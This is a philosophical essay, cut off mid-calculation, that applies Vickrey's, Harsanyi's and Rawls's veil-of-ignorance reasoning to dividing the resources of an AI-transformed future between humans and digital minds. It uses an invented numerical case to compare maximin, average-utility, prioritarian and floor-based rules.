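# Veil of ignorance reasoning for dividing resources in an AI-transformed future

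## The thought experiment and the resources to be divided

The veil of ignorance is a thought experiment for testing whether a way of dividing things is fair. Someone has to choose the rules by which a group will share money, rights or land before she learns which member of the group she is. If she would accept a rule without knowing this, nobody can complain that the rule favours its author. *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance* (Gustafsson and Mogensen, 2025) describes the theory of justice built on this idea, in which justice requires whatever principles rational, self-interested people would choose if they lacked the knowledge that would let them favour themselves.

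Economists and philosophers developed the test between the 1940s and the 1970s, mostly with incomes and civil rights in mind. More recently, a few writers on AI have raised the question of how to divide much greater resources. Advanced AI could multiply the world's wealth, eventually bring the matter and energy of other star systems within reach, and create new beings with a claim to some of these resources.

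### Vickrey, Harsanyi and Rawls

The economist William Vickrey was the first to describe this thought experiment, in an informal paragraph in 1945. Mongin (2001) quotes the core of it in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*. A person compares several possible economies. He knows every income in each one but not which would be his, and he has "an equal chance of landing in the shoes of each member". Vickrey gave no reason for making the chances equal.

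John Harsanyi, also an economist, independently published much the same argument in 1953 and gave it a moral reading. He proposed that an impartial judgment about a society is the preference a person would have if he knew nothing of his own place in it or of the places of the people he loves. This rules out favouritism towards one's children as well as selfishness. In a footnote to his 1955 paper, Harsanyi added that the chooser must take on the tastes of whoever holds each position and judge a life by what it is worth to the person living it, whereas Vickrey's chooser keeps his own tastes in every position he imagines. Mongin thinks this makes Vickrey's version the weaker one, because a person who keeps his own preferences has not really set aside his own point of view.

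The name "veil of ignorance" comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) calls the full choice situation the original position. In it, self-interested parties meet as equals behind the veil and agree, once and for all, on the principles for their society. No party knows her class, social rank, talents, intelligence, strength, psychological quirks or idea of a good life. Davies, in the introductory text *John Rawls and the "Veil of Ignorance"*, adds that the parties do not know how their society is organised, though they keep a general knowledge of human life. The original position is a way of arguing, not a meeting Rawls thought had taken place, and anyone can enter it by arguing without the information the veil hides.

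A party behind the veil does not know her own interests, so Rawls has her pursue primary goods, which help almost any life go well whatever its aims. These goods are rights, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. Davies describes the social bases of self-respect as what a person needs to feel like an equal member of society. Even if a party knows nothing else about herself, she knows that she wants more primary goods rather than less.

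Vickrey and Harsanyi describe one person judging alone, whereas Rawls has in mind a general agreement among representatives of a society's members, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* stresses. The two approaches may differ little in practice, because if all the parties lack the same information and reason in the same way, an argument that persuades one should persuade the rest.

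### Why ignorance should make the choice fair

Rawls uses taxes to explain the purpose of the veil. A man who knows he is rich may find it rational to propose that taxes for welfare count as unjust, while a man who knows he is poor would most likely propose the opposite. If neither knows how much he owns, neither can tailor the principle to his own case. Rawls's parties still take no interest in one another's interests, but each can protect himself only by protecting whoever he might turn out to be.

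In an ordinary bargain, each side knows what it holds, what it could do alone and how badly the other side needs a deal, and these facts determine the shares. Rawls calls the result of the original position a fair "agreement or bargain", even though no party there knows whether she has anything to bargain with. He also insists that the rights secured by justice must not be subject to political bargaining.

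Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider what bargaining would mean in a world that people share with conscious machines. They see some merit in weighting claims by bargaining power, because it would prevent beings with enormous needs from overriding everyone else's claims merely by having those needs. But the approach comes "perilously close to 'might makes right'", and it offers no guidance to anyone who wants to help the weak regardless of their power. Power can also change hands, so if humans are entitled to most of the resources because they are stronger today, they would be entitled to very little once the machines became stronger.

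Shulman and Bostrom also make the converse point that a powerful agent with good alternatives may see no reason to cooperate with a scheme that gives every agent's preferences an equal say. The same worry applies to any division chosen behind a veil of ignorance. Such a division can be fair by that test and still fail once powerful agents learn how strong their position is.

### Two rules for choosing

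Rawls separates his description of the choice situation from the principles he thinks people would choose in it, and concedes that a reader may accept one and reject the other. The veil alone does not determine the choice, because the chooser also needs a rule for ranking the options when she does not know who she will be.

Write uᵢ(x) for the welfare of individual i under division x, and let there be n individuals. Maximin is the rule that picks the option whose worst-off position is best:

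**choose x to maximise min [u₁(x), u₂(x), …, uₙ(x)]**

The average-utility rule, which is Harsanyi's, picks the option with the highest average welfare:

**choose x to maximise (1/n) × [u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x)]**

Suppose both members of one society have a welfare of 50, while the two members of another have 40 and 100. Maximin favours the first society because its worst-off member has 50 rather than 40, while the average-utility rule favours the second because its average is 70 rather than 50.

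Harsanyi's formula comes from expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the theory with very little mathematics. Each possible outcome is given a number. A person values a gamble by multiplying each outcome's number by its probability and adding the results, and she prefers the gamble with the higher total. Harsanyi treats a society as a gamble of this kind. He assumes that the chooser has an equal chance of being each of n people, which is called the equiprobability assumption. Every probability is then 1/n, so the total is the average. Rawls rejects this assumption. His parties have no probabilities to work with, so, in Davies's summary, they play it safe and look to the worst position. Whether Harsanyi or Rawls is right is still disputed.

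The maximin formula simplifies Rawls's view a good deal. He puts equal basic rights ahead of any such calculation and applies something like maximin only to social and economic inequalities. His difference principle requires these inequalities to benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. In his mature work, he measures who is worst off by primary goods rather than welfare.

The two rules also need different information. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) points out that a welfare version of maximin requires comparing levels of welfare, to judge whether one person is worse off than another. A sum or an average requires comparing differences in welfare. Harsanyi's example is judging which friend would gain most from a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. He thinks people make such judgments tolerably well in ordinary life but expects significant errors when the other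 person comes from a very different culture, and a machine would be considerably more foreign to us than that person.

### What there would be to divide

The usual estimates of the stakes appear in a footnote to *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018). Bostrom and his coauthors suppose that this century will bring superintelligence, meaning general AI that greatly outstrips human thinking and drives rapid advances across the economy. They call this prospect controversial and speculative, and explore its consequences without defending it as a forecast.

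On that assumption, economic growth might speed up by several orders of magnitude. Later, self-replicating spacecraft could travel between galaxies, build an industrial base from whatever matter they found, and launch more spacecraft. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that 10^18 to 10^20 stars are within reach. Over the remaining lifespan of the universe, those stars could support something like 10^35 biological human lives. If the lives were digital, the figure would be around 10^58 or more.

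All of this is speculative. It assumes that spacecraft can reach a meaningful fraction of the speed of light, that the observable universe has no other civilisations, and that engineers can learn to build on the scale of stars. Most of the potential would also take immense stretches of time to realise. Still, a thousandfold error in any of the figures would leave much the same problem. The gap between the biological and digital estimates matters more. The digital estimate is 10^23 times the biological one, so the number of lives the resources could support depends almost entirely on whether those lives are biological or digital.

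Nobody yet knows who will build such AI or where, and Bostrom and colleagues suggest that this uncertainty already acts as a partial veil of ignorance in the real world.

### Who would claim a share

Humans are the familiar claimants, but their position would be new. The resources are so vast that a tiny fraction of them would make every living person richer than anyone in history.

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and may be conscious or have interests that matter morally. Whether such minds are possible is an open question. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious, and note that some theories of moral status do not require consciousness. Bostrom and colleagues list ways these minds could differ from biological ones: easy and rapid copying, different running speeds, exotic motivations, no visible body and potentially no limit on lifespan.

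Some of them might also be far better than humans at turning resources into well-being. Shulman and Bostrom call such a being a super-beneficiary. The older term is "utility monster", which the philosopher Robert Nozick used in an objection to utilitarianism. If a creature gained enough from everyone else's sacrifices, utilitarianism seems to imply that everyone should make those sacrifices. Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways a being could come close to this, several of them quite mundane. For example, digital minds might need very little energy. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it could support 120 months of digital life instead of one month of human life. Digital minds might also run faster, and a fast enough mind could have thousands of years of experience in a calendar year.

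A stranger route is a mind with preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. A human chooser who pictures that life with her own tastes will find it empty. Harsanyi's 1955 footnote matters here because under his veil she has to judge the life by the tastes of the mind that lives it, and by those tastes it is going extremely well. She can avoid this conclusion only by denying, as some philosophers do, that such odd preferences count towards anyone's well-being.

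The remaining claimants are rival value systems, or competing views about what the resources are for. A total utilitarian wants as much welfare as possible, wherever it occurs. Other people care most about their families, their faith, the relief of suffering among wild animals, or some artistic project. A value system feels nothing when it loses out, so its claim depends on those who hold it. Rawls's veil already covers this case, because his parties do not know their own idea of the good and must allow that their spiritual aims may conflict. The agreement they could reach depends heavily on whether the values are satiable, so that a small share of resources meets them almost fully, or insatiable, so that each further unit matters as much as the last.

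### The running case

Shulman and Bostrom reduce the conflict between humans and digital minds to a choice among three policies. Policy A gives 100% of resources to humans, policy B gives 100% to super-beneficiaries, and policy C gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For a total utilitarian, C is about 99.99% as good as B. For an ordinary human, they suggest, C may be "90+%" as desirable as A, because 0.01% of the total would still be enormous. They favour making C more likely at the expense of both A and B. Their reasons, none of which depends on a veil of ignorance, are hedging against moral error, respect for moral pluralism, game-theoretic considerations, and realpolitik.

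To see what a veil would add, it helps to have numbers that fit the two formulas. The running case is an invented world of 10 billion humans and 990 billion digital minds. Let s be the humans' share of all resources, written as a fraction, so that 1% is 0.01. Within each group everyone gets the same. Then:

- **Welfare of each human** = 100 + 2.5 × log₁₀(s), and 0 if s = 0
- **Welfare of each digital mind** = 100 × (1 − s)

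| Humans' share (s) | Each human | Each digital mind | Origin of the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | Policy B |
| 0.01% | 90 | 99.99 | Policy C |
| 1% | 95 | 99 | Equal shares per head |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | Policy A |

Three of the four rows follow Shulman and Bostrom's policies. The fourth, in which humans get 1% of the resources, is an addition. Humans make up 1% of the population, so this split gives each human exactly as much as each digital mind. The welfare numbers are invented. The 90 and the 99.99 are modeled on Shulman and Bostrom's rough percentages, and nothing else in the table is supported by evidence.

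Because of the logarithm, each human loses only 2.5 points when the humans' share falls tenfold, whether from 100% to 10% or from 0.1% to 0.01%. Each digital mind loses one point for every 1% of resources that goes to humans. So from the first row to the second, each human gains 90 points and each digital mind loses 0.01. From the second row to the third, each human gains another 5 points and each digital mind loses another 0.99, and there are 99 digital minds for every human.

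A critic could reject several of the case's assumptions. It puts humans and digital minds on a single scale from 0 to 100, which assumes away the problem of comparing them. It keeps the population fixed, although an obvious use for spare resources would be to make more digital minds. And its digital minds are not super-beneficiaries at every level of resources. Humans gain far more from the first small share, and the next unit does more good for digital minds only after humans have that share.

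Even someone who grants all of that cannot read the right answer off the table. She has to settle several matters, and the order makes a difference:

1. **The rule.** It comes first because it determines which other facts count. Maximin looks only at the worst position, so it makes no difference to it whether there are 990 billion digital minds or 990. The average depends on how many there are.
2. **Who is behind the veil, and how to count them.** If the chooser could only turn out to be a human, both rules pick the 100% row. If she could only turn out to be a digital mind, both pick the 0% row. Copies, and people who may never exist, make the count harder still.
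3. **What she is dividing.** The table divides resources by the welfare they produce. She could instead give each party a fair claim on the resources themselves and leave the parties to trade and insure.
4. **How far the division reaches.** It may have to cover rival value systems as well as individuals, and later generations as well as the present one. She also has to decide whether the whole world sits behind one veil or each country behind its own.

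## Choosing between the worst-off position and the average

A chooser has to settle on a rule before picking one of the four rows in the running case, because maximin and average utility can lead to different choices. To apply maximin, she needs only the list of positions and the welfare in each. She picks the 1% row, where the worst position has a welfare of 95. To apply the average-utility rule, she also needs to know how many individuals are in each position, because those numbers set her chances of landing there. With 990 billion digital minds, she picks the 0.01% row, which has an average welfare of 99.89. If there were only 990 digital minds and the welfare figures stayed the same, she would pick the 100% row under the average-utility rule but still pick the 1% row under maximin.

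### From an equal chance to the average

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, thinks that everyone has two sets of preferences. A wealthy capitalist who expects to be a minor official under socialism has a personal preference for capitalism. His moral preference is the one he would have behind the veil, with an equal chance of being anyone. The rest of the derivation is short:

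1. Under each social system x, the chooser faces a lottery over n positions, and each position has probability 1/n.
2. Her preferences among lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility theory. One axiom is that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Another is that a given chance of a more valuable prize is better than the same chance of a less valuable one. The others are more technical.
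3. Anyone who obeys the axioms ranks lotteries by expected utility. System x is therefore worth (1/n) × u₁(x) + (1/n) × u₂(x) + … + (1/n) × uₙ(x) to her, where uᵢ(x) is the value of i's life by i's own tastes.
4. That sum is the average utility in x, so she prefers whichever system has the higher average.

As long as the population stays the same size, the system with the highest average also has the highest total.

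Rawls objects to the first step because he does not think the parties should use probabilities without evidence, though he agrees that equal ones are reasonable if they use any. Harsanyi replies that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose a person can choose one of two free bets, one that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if she loses. Whichever bet he chooses, he acts as if that result had at least an even chance. Similarly, a maximin chooser acts as if she were nearly certain to end up in the worst position, and Harsanyi sees no justification for assigning that such a high probability.

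The betting example shows at most that a rational chooser acts on some probabilities, not that those probabilities are equal. Harsanyi gives two reasons for making them equal. The first is the principle of indifference, under which a person assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when they know nothing that favours any of them. The second is the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same initial weight. The moral reason seems better, since nobody really faces this lottery, but it makes equal weight a premise of the argument rather than a conclusion.

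The third step needs a common scale for different individuals' welfare. Harsanyi thinks one exists because the same basic psychological laws govern the preferences of all human beings. If I had your biology and your life history, I would have your tastes too, so comparing our welfare means comparing two possible states of me. Digital minds have no biological inheritance, and their designers might give them a psychology that follows other laws. His postulate therefore does not support the single scale from 0 to 100 in the running case.

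Granting the scale, the chooser in the running case has a 1% chance of being human and a 99% chance of being a digital mind. Her expected welfare is:

**0.01 × [100 + 2.5 × log₁₀(s)] + 0.99 × 100 × (1 − s)**

Average welfare is highest when a tiny further transfer to humans would add as much to their part of the average as it takes from the digital minds' part. That happens when 0.025 / (s × ln 10) = 99, or s ≈ 0.00011. Humans then get about 0.011% of the resources, each human has a welfare of 90.1, and each digital mind has 99.99. The result is close to Shulman and Bostrom's policy C, but only because of the particular numbers in this case. Less comfortably, giving humans nothing produces a slightly higher average (99.00) than equal shares per head (98.96).

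### The theorem without a veil

Harsanyi's 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, also contains a result that does not rely on the veil of ignorance, now known as the aggregation theorem. Greaves sets out its three assumptions in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The first two are that the ranking of lotteries as better or worse overall obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, and that the ranking for each individual does too. The third is that if one lottery is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall, and strictly better overall if it is also better for somebody. Together, these assumptions imply that overall goodness is a sum of individual utilities.

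The difficulty is that expected utility theory does not fix the zero or the unit of each person's utility. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten leaves her preferences unchanged but gives her ten times the influence on the sum. The theorem guarantees only that some choice of units works. Weymark, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, therefore describes both of Harsanyi's results as supporting "weighted utilitarian" rules. In the running case, the theorem does not rule out weighting each human's welfare 1,000 times as heavily as each digital mind's, which would raise the humans' share from 0.011% to 11%.

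The economist Amartya Sen and Weymark also deny that these utilities have to measure welfare. Suppose a woman thinks a decent life for certain would be exactly as good for her as a coin toss between a terrible life and a superb one. In expected utility theory, the decent life's utility is then halfway between the other two. But her welfare in the decent life might be only 40% of the way from the terrible life to the superb one, and she might rate it equal to the coin toss because she dislikes gambling. If so, Harsanyi has derived a sum of something other than welfare, and his conclusion is not utilitarianism.

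Rawls similarly objects that attitudes to gambling have no moral significance. Harsanyi answers that the risks people take show how much they care about things. Someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 must want the $1,000 very badly and hardly mind losing the $5.

Greaves defends Harsanyi differently. She argues that before decision theory, people could say which of two lives went better, but the way they used words like "well-being" didn't settle whether one gap in well-being was exactly twice another. There was therefore no separate quantity that Harsanyi's utilities could fail to measure, and he was free to propose a scale. She calls the dispute a "semantic storm in a teacup". Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, start instead from a utilitarian ranking of riskless options and prove that anyone who meets the theorem's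 conditions must rank social states by a weighted version of the utilitarian sum.

Both defences therefore leave the weights undecided, a criticism Greaves accepts outright. This is the more serious of the two criticisms for a division between humans and digital minds, because even with an agreed scale for each being, somebody still has to decide how a unit of human welfare compares with a unit of a digital mind's.

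### Rawls's case for the worst-off position

Rawls defends maximin both as a rule for choosing under uncertainty and as a standard of fairness. He recommends the rule only under three unusual conditions. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), he calls these "two very different things" and gives reasons for the standard of fairness that do not depend on the rule of choice.

One of Rawls's arguments for maximin is based on what he calls the strains of commitment. The parties choose once and for all and in good faith, so they may not accept a principle unless they expect to be able to live by it however things turn out. The average-utility rule can require some people to have much worse lives so that others who are already better off gain more. A party who gambled on this rule and lost might find that she could not keep her word. Under maximin, she would at least know that any other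 arrangement would have left somebody as badly off as she is, or worse.

Rawls also argues that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons. It can make sense for someone to endure a painful year for ten good ones, because she will be there to enjoy them. She isn't compensated if the good years go to someone else. Harsanyi's chooser treats n lives as n possible outcomes of a single gamble, but once the veil lifts, n different people have to live them, and the person in the worst position gets nothing from the good outcomes that made the gamble attractive.

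Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, concludes that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about moral ideals, not a technical point in decision theory. Rawls's model reflects autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality, while Harsanyi's reflects an impersonal concern for everyone's utility. This conclusion seems right at least about the separateness of persons, since no theorem about lotteries can show whether one person's gain makes up for another's loss.

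### Harsanyi's counterexamples and the reply

Harsanyi thinks the two theories agree in most everyday situations, so he tests them where they disagree. In his first example, a New Yorker can choose between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that she would have to fly to. The plane might crash, so under maximin she must stay in New York, however safe the flight or good the job. By the same reasoning, she could never cross a street. This example is a problem only for maximin as a rule of choice.

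Other examples challenge the difference principle itself. A doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. The first is otherwise healthy and would recover fully with the drug, while the second has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. The principle gives the drug to the second patient because he is worse off. In another example, a society can spend a surplus on teaching mathematics to someone with exceptional talent and a passion for the subject, or on training that would help a severely disabled person very slightly. The principle gives priority to the disabled person, even if many other people would then have no higher education at all.

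Rawls thinks priority for the worst-off follows from Kant's principle that people must treat one another as ends and never merely as means. Harsanyi finds this forced, because refusing somebody resources he had no prior claim to does not use him as a means. If it did, refusing the healthy patient the drug would use her even more, because her need is greater. Rawls also argues that a choice based on maximin is easier to justify to other people, including the chooser's own descendants. Harsanyi thinks the opposite, because if the original position had really happened, almost anyone could complain that an ancestor had voted to give up a life-saving drug for a trivial benefit to the worst-off person.

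In his 1974 paper, Rawls answered that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for a society's institutions and not for doctors choosing between patients. In a postscript, Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense". He argued that a health service also has to decide whether to favour the patients who would benefit most or the most hopelessly ill, and that in a large country this decision affects hundreds of thousands of people. He asked what number of people could possibly mark the boundary between one set of moral principles and another.

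Harsanyi is right that size alone cannot matter, and dividing the resources of many star systems is a macro question by any standard. But Rawls could have given a better answer, which is that the difference principle compares primary goods, and the cancer patient is worst off in health, which is not on Rawls's list. The principle therefore does not imply that he should get the drug. However, every society has to ration medicine somehow, and the difference principle could not then be used to decide how.

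### What maximin gives humans

In the running case, human welfare rises and digital welfare falls as s increases, so the worst position is best where the two are equal:

**100 + 2.5 × log₁₀(s) = 100 × (1 − s)**

The solution is s ≈ 0.036, so humans get about 3.6% of the resources and everybody has a welfare of 96.4. Their share is about 330 times what humans get under the average-utility rule, but each human gains only about 6 points of welfare and each digital mind loses less than 4.

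The rules diverge much more if digital minds are ten times better at turning resources into welfare, so that each of them has 1,000 × (1 − s). Under the average-utility rule, the humans' share falls to about 0.0011%. The same resources do ten times as much good for digital minds as before, so humans keep only the first and most valuable tenth of what they had. Under maximin, the humans' share rises to about 90%, because digital minds reach the human level of welfare with a tenth of the resources, and giving them more would make humans the worst off.

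| Basis of the division | Humans' share | Each human | Each digital mind | Humans' share (tenfold) | Each human (tenfold) | Each digital mind (tenfold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 0.011% | 90.1 | 99.99 | 0.0011% | 87.6 | 999.99 |
| Maximin, by welfare | 3.6% | 96.4 | 96.4 | 90% | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Equal resources per head | 1% | 95 | 99 | 1% | 95 | 990 |

Giving humans 90% looks much like Harsanyi's example of the mathematics lessons. If humans already had 3.6% in the tenfold case, raising their share to 90% would add about 3.5 points to each human's welfare and subtract about 864 from each digital mind's.

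Rawls can avoid this result because he compares primary goods, not welfare. If the resources in the running case stand for income and wealth, the worst-off individual is the one with the smallest bundle. With a fixed total, the smallest bundle is largest when all bundles are equal, so humans get 1% however efficient the digital minds are. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, notes that equal division of income and wealth is also the benchmark in Rawls's later argument that the difference principle satisfies reciprocity. Rawls would allow unequal shares if they made the smallest bundle bigger, for example by encouraging production, but they can't do that in the running case because the total is fixed.

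### Super-beneficiaries and the utility monster

The tenfold case is a mild version of what Shulman and Bostrom have in mind. Three of their nine paths to super-beneficiaries came up earlier: low living costs, high speed and preferences that are easy to satisfy. Two others concern pleasure. Designers could build digital minds without the boredom and tolerance that reduce pleasure in humans, and might also give them pleasures more intense than any human brain can produce. The argument is that a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, while no single meal or mating affects its reproduction nearly as much per second. Natural selection would therefore have favored making the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, and engineers would not have to copy that imbalance.

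The remaining four paths are fast reproduction, stronger preferences, size, and a greater supply of goods such as knowledge, achievement and friendship. Size matters because a mind's capacity for welfare may not grow at the same rate as the resources it needs. Vast numbers of tiny minds would produce the most welfare if capacity grows more slowly, and a few giant minds would if it grows faster. Human-sized minds would be the most efficient only by coincidence.

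An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, criticises several of the paths. Fast reproduction makes digital minds numerous but doesn't make each one efficient. A mind that never tired of a pleasure might get stuck repeating it, which would be a poor life on any view that values a balance of goods. The post also suggests that the most intense possible pleasure may be equally intense for every conscious mind. These doubts are fair, but only one path needs to work, and the paths based on low living costs and high speed depend least on a contested theory of well-being. However, according to the post, the paper offers little evidence that digital minds would be cheaper to keep alive.

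Nozick objected that utilitarianism would sacrifice everyone to a creature like this, but in the tenfold case the average-utility rule does not. Humans keep a welfare of 87.6, because the first small share of resources does more good for them than it could do for anyone else. This result depends entirely on the shape of the human welfare curve. If human welfare were simply 100 × s, humans would get nothing even without the tenfold advantage. If each tenfold cut in resources cost a human 10 points instead of 2.5, humans in the original case would get 0.044% and have a welfare of only 66. The curve follows Shulman and Bostrom's rough figure of 90% for policy C. The same post criticizes them for not explaining where the figure comes from, and mentions that Bostrom once suggested humans might find expensive new ways to live extremely well.

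Humans have less protection when the population can change. FSH, a philosopher writing during a Center for AI Safety fellowship, imagines using the resources that support one happy human to support ten digital minds, each with 100 times the well-being. Each such replacement raises both total and average well-being, until no humans are left. The running case fixes the population, so it shows how the average-utility rule treats humans who are certain to exist, but it gives no reason to keep them in existence.

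A utilitarian can reply that intuitions about such creatures are unreliable. Shulman and Bostrom report that the philosopher Derek Parfit found it hard even to imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as the best human life. They also point out that non-utilitarians face the problem too. If digital minds have an equal right to a basic income and multiply quickly, an equal payment would soon fall below what a human needs to survive. The Forum post answers that a higher payment for humans need not be unfair, since governments already pay disability benefits to people with greater needs, but this does not show that a government could afford the higher payment.

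Another response is to rescale everyone's utility so that each individual's worst option is 0 and best option is 1. Karni and Weymark add an axiom of impartiality to Harsanyi's framework and derive equal weights for utilities scaled this way. In the running case, this rescaling would cancel the digital minds' tenfold advantage and return the humans' share to 0.011%. Shulman and Bostrom object that such methods may give a digital thermostat the same weight as a complex mind.

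The utility monster is therefore a real problem for the average-utility rule, but it does not settle the choice in favour of maximin, because welfare maximin has a similar problem. A creature so bad at benefiting from resources that it stays the worst off would keep its claim to the next unit, however little good that unit did.

### Rules in between

Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. A simple version takes the square root of each individual's welfare before adding them up, so a point of welfare adds more to the total when it goes to someone who has little. In the running case, this raises the humans' share only slightly, from 0.011% to 0.012%, because humans at 90 are not much worse off than digital minds at 99.99. In the tenfold case, humans get about 0.0037%, roughly three times their share under the plain average. Functions that curve more sharply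 give more priority to the worst off and bring the result closer to maximin.

FSH applies the same idea to whole groups. If digital minds are 1,000 times as efficient as humans, taking the square root of each group's total welfare gives humans about 0.1% of the resources. If they are 10,000 times as efficient, humans get about 0.01%, the same as in policy C. Using a logarithm instead splits the resources about evenly. Much depends on how one draws the groups, since treating every individual as a separate group turns the view back into ordinary prioritarianism. A self-interested chooser behind a veil would also have little reason to adopt FSH, because her own life could go badly even if her group's total welfare were enormous.

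An average with a guaranteed floor suits such a chooser better. She maximises the average but rejects any division that leaves someone below a set level of welfare. Many participants in veil-of-ignorance experiments prefer this kind of rule. A floor of 90 makes no difference in the original running case, where humans already have 90.1. In the tenfold case, it raises the humans' share from 0.0011% to 0.01% and lowers the average by about 0.06 points out of 991.

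Critics can fairly ask why the floor is set at 90. Below the floor, a tiny shortfall for one individual outweighs any gain to the rest, which is the feature Harsanyi disliked in maximin. A floor of 95 would lower the average by nearly 10 points in the tenfold case and give humans 1%, the same as equal shares per head. Setting the floor at the highest level everybody could have at once would make the rule the same as maximin.

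## Whether abundance removes the case for maximin

Rawls does not recommend maximin for choices in general. He calls it an "unusual rule" and thinks it is plausible only when a choice has three features:

1. The chooser cannot estimate how likely the various outcomes are, or can do so only very insecurely.
2. She cares very little about what she might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees her.
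3. The other options have outcomes that she could hardly accept.

Rawls thinks the original position has all these features to a high degree. A very rich AI economy might seem to lack them, because a chooser has less to fear from a gamble if even the poorest person lives very well.

Wealth cannot change what the parties behind Rawls's veil choose, because they do not know how rich their society is. But someone dividing the gains from advanced AI knows there is a lot to divide. Her veil is thinner, so she has to check whether the conditions for using maximin still hold.

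### What the chooser still cannot estimate

She still does not know who she will be in a larger economy, so wealth alone does not change the first condition. The arrival of AI may even strengthen it. Rawls's parties cannot list the possible states of their society, let alone assign them probabilities, and someone who has no idea how many digital minds there will be is in much the same position.

According to the Effective Altruism Forum post *The singularity is a veil of ignorance*, the more change people expect from AI, the less they can count on keeping their present advantages, and the more they should reason as if they were in Rawls's original position. An American who expects enough upheaval should lower her estimate of her future income towards the world median, which the post puts at $3,500 a year.

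Bostrom and colleagues conclude, more modestly, that most people would benefit from an insurance-like scheme that shared out some of the gains, because most people value each extra dollar less as they get richer. The same goes for power, since most people would rather have control of their own life for certain than a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none.

This is a good argument for sharing but a weak one for maximin, because buying insurance involves weighing probabilities, which maximin ignores. The average-utility rule already favours insurance for anyone whose welfare rises more slowly as she gets richer.

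### Gains above the minimum

Whether the second condition holds depends on what kind of being the chooser might turn out to be. Suppose the economy in the running case grows a thousandfold while the population stays the same. Each group's welfare still depends on resources in the same way, so the invented formulas become:

- **Welfare of each human** = 100 + 2.5 × log₁₀(1,000 × s)
- **Welfare of each digital mind** = 100 × 1,000 × (1 − s)

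| Basis of the division | Humans' share | Each human | Each digital mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 0.000011% | 90.1 | about 100,000 |
| Equal resources per head | 1% | 102.5 | 99,000 |
| Maximin, by welfare | 99.9% | 107.5 | 107.5 |

Under the average-utility rule, humans end up with the same amount of resources as before the growth, and digital minds get all the increase. Under maximin, humans get nearly everything, for the same reason as in the tenfold case.

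A chooser who knew she would be human could gain almost nothing above the 107.5 that maximin guarantees, so abundance makes the second condition stronger for her. But the condition fails completely for a chooser who might be a digital mind, because she would give up nearly 100,000 points of welfare for the same guarantee. Behind the veil, the chooser does not know whether she is human or digital, so she can hardly be indifferent to gains that large.

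Rawls saw a version of this problem. In one of his examples, the first option pays either 0 or n, and the second pays either 1/n or 1. Maximin picks the second option however large n is. If n is a million, that means giving up a chance at a million to guarantee at least a millionth. Rawls concedes that this becomes irrational at some point. He also finds it "extraordinary" that the justice of a billion-dollar gain for the better-off could depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. Part of his answer is that the difference principle isn't meant for such abstract possibilities, but dividing star systems among minds with very different needs is uncomfortably close to that kind of case.

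Rawls also defends the second condition in a way that does not depend on how much people own. His parties put basic liberties first and would not risk them for any economic gain. Even a chooser who might be a digital mind therefore has a reason to insist on equal liberties, but she cannot use this defence to decide how to divide the wealth once everyone's liberties are safe.

### Outcomes that nobody could accept

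Rawls's examples of intolerable outcomes are slavery, serfdom and other serious losses of liberty, all of which can exist in a rich society. If humans get 0% of the resources in the enlarged running case, average welfare is 99,000 but every human has a welfare of 0. Whether the third condition holds therefore depends on who is excluded, and total wealth is a poor guide to that.

The legal scholar Kop (2022), in *Abundance and Equality*, expects technology to end scarcity in more and more areas, "but not everywhere or for everybody". A commenter on the LessWrong post *Post-scarcity is bullshit* lists people who might be shut out, including prison inmates, drug addicts and members of the Taliban. Growing wealth has helped the poor in the past, but partly because the rich needed their labour.

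That need may disappear. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, warns that societies would have less incentive to care about humans if AI could replace human workers. An Astral Codex Ten essay makes a similar point about democracy, noting that rich countries have so far depended on skilled workers who could demand a share of the proceeds. But it also suggests that a very rich world might need only a little redistribution and private charity for the poor to live extremely well.

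Abundance lets a society include everyone using only a small share of its wealth, but it does not give anybody a reason to do so. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with foreign aid. If a state were so rich that 0.1% of its output could give the whole world an excellent quality of life, it might not matter much whether it gave 0.1% or 10%, but it would matter enormously that it gave more than 0%.

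Someone with $10 million a year might not mind that another family owned several galaxies. That seems reasonable as long as her income is secure. But if the galaxy owners could take it away whenever they liked, she would have a serious complaint even while she was rich.

### The price of a guaranteed minimum

Bostrom and colleagues also imagine an economy large enough for 5% of its output to pay every human a basic income of $40,000 a year. The calculation runs as follows:

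- **Annual cost:** 7.6 billion people × $40,000 = $304 trillion
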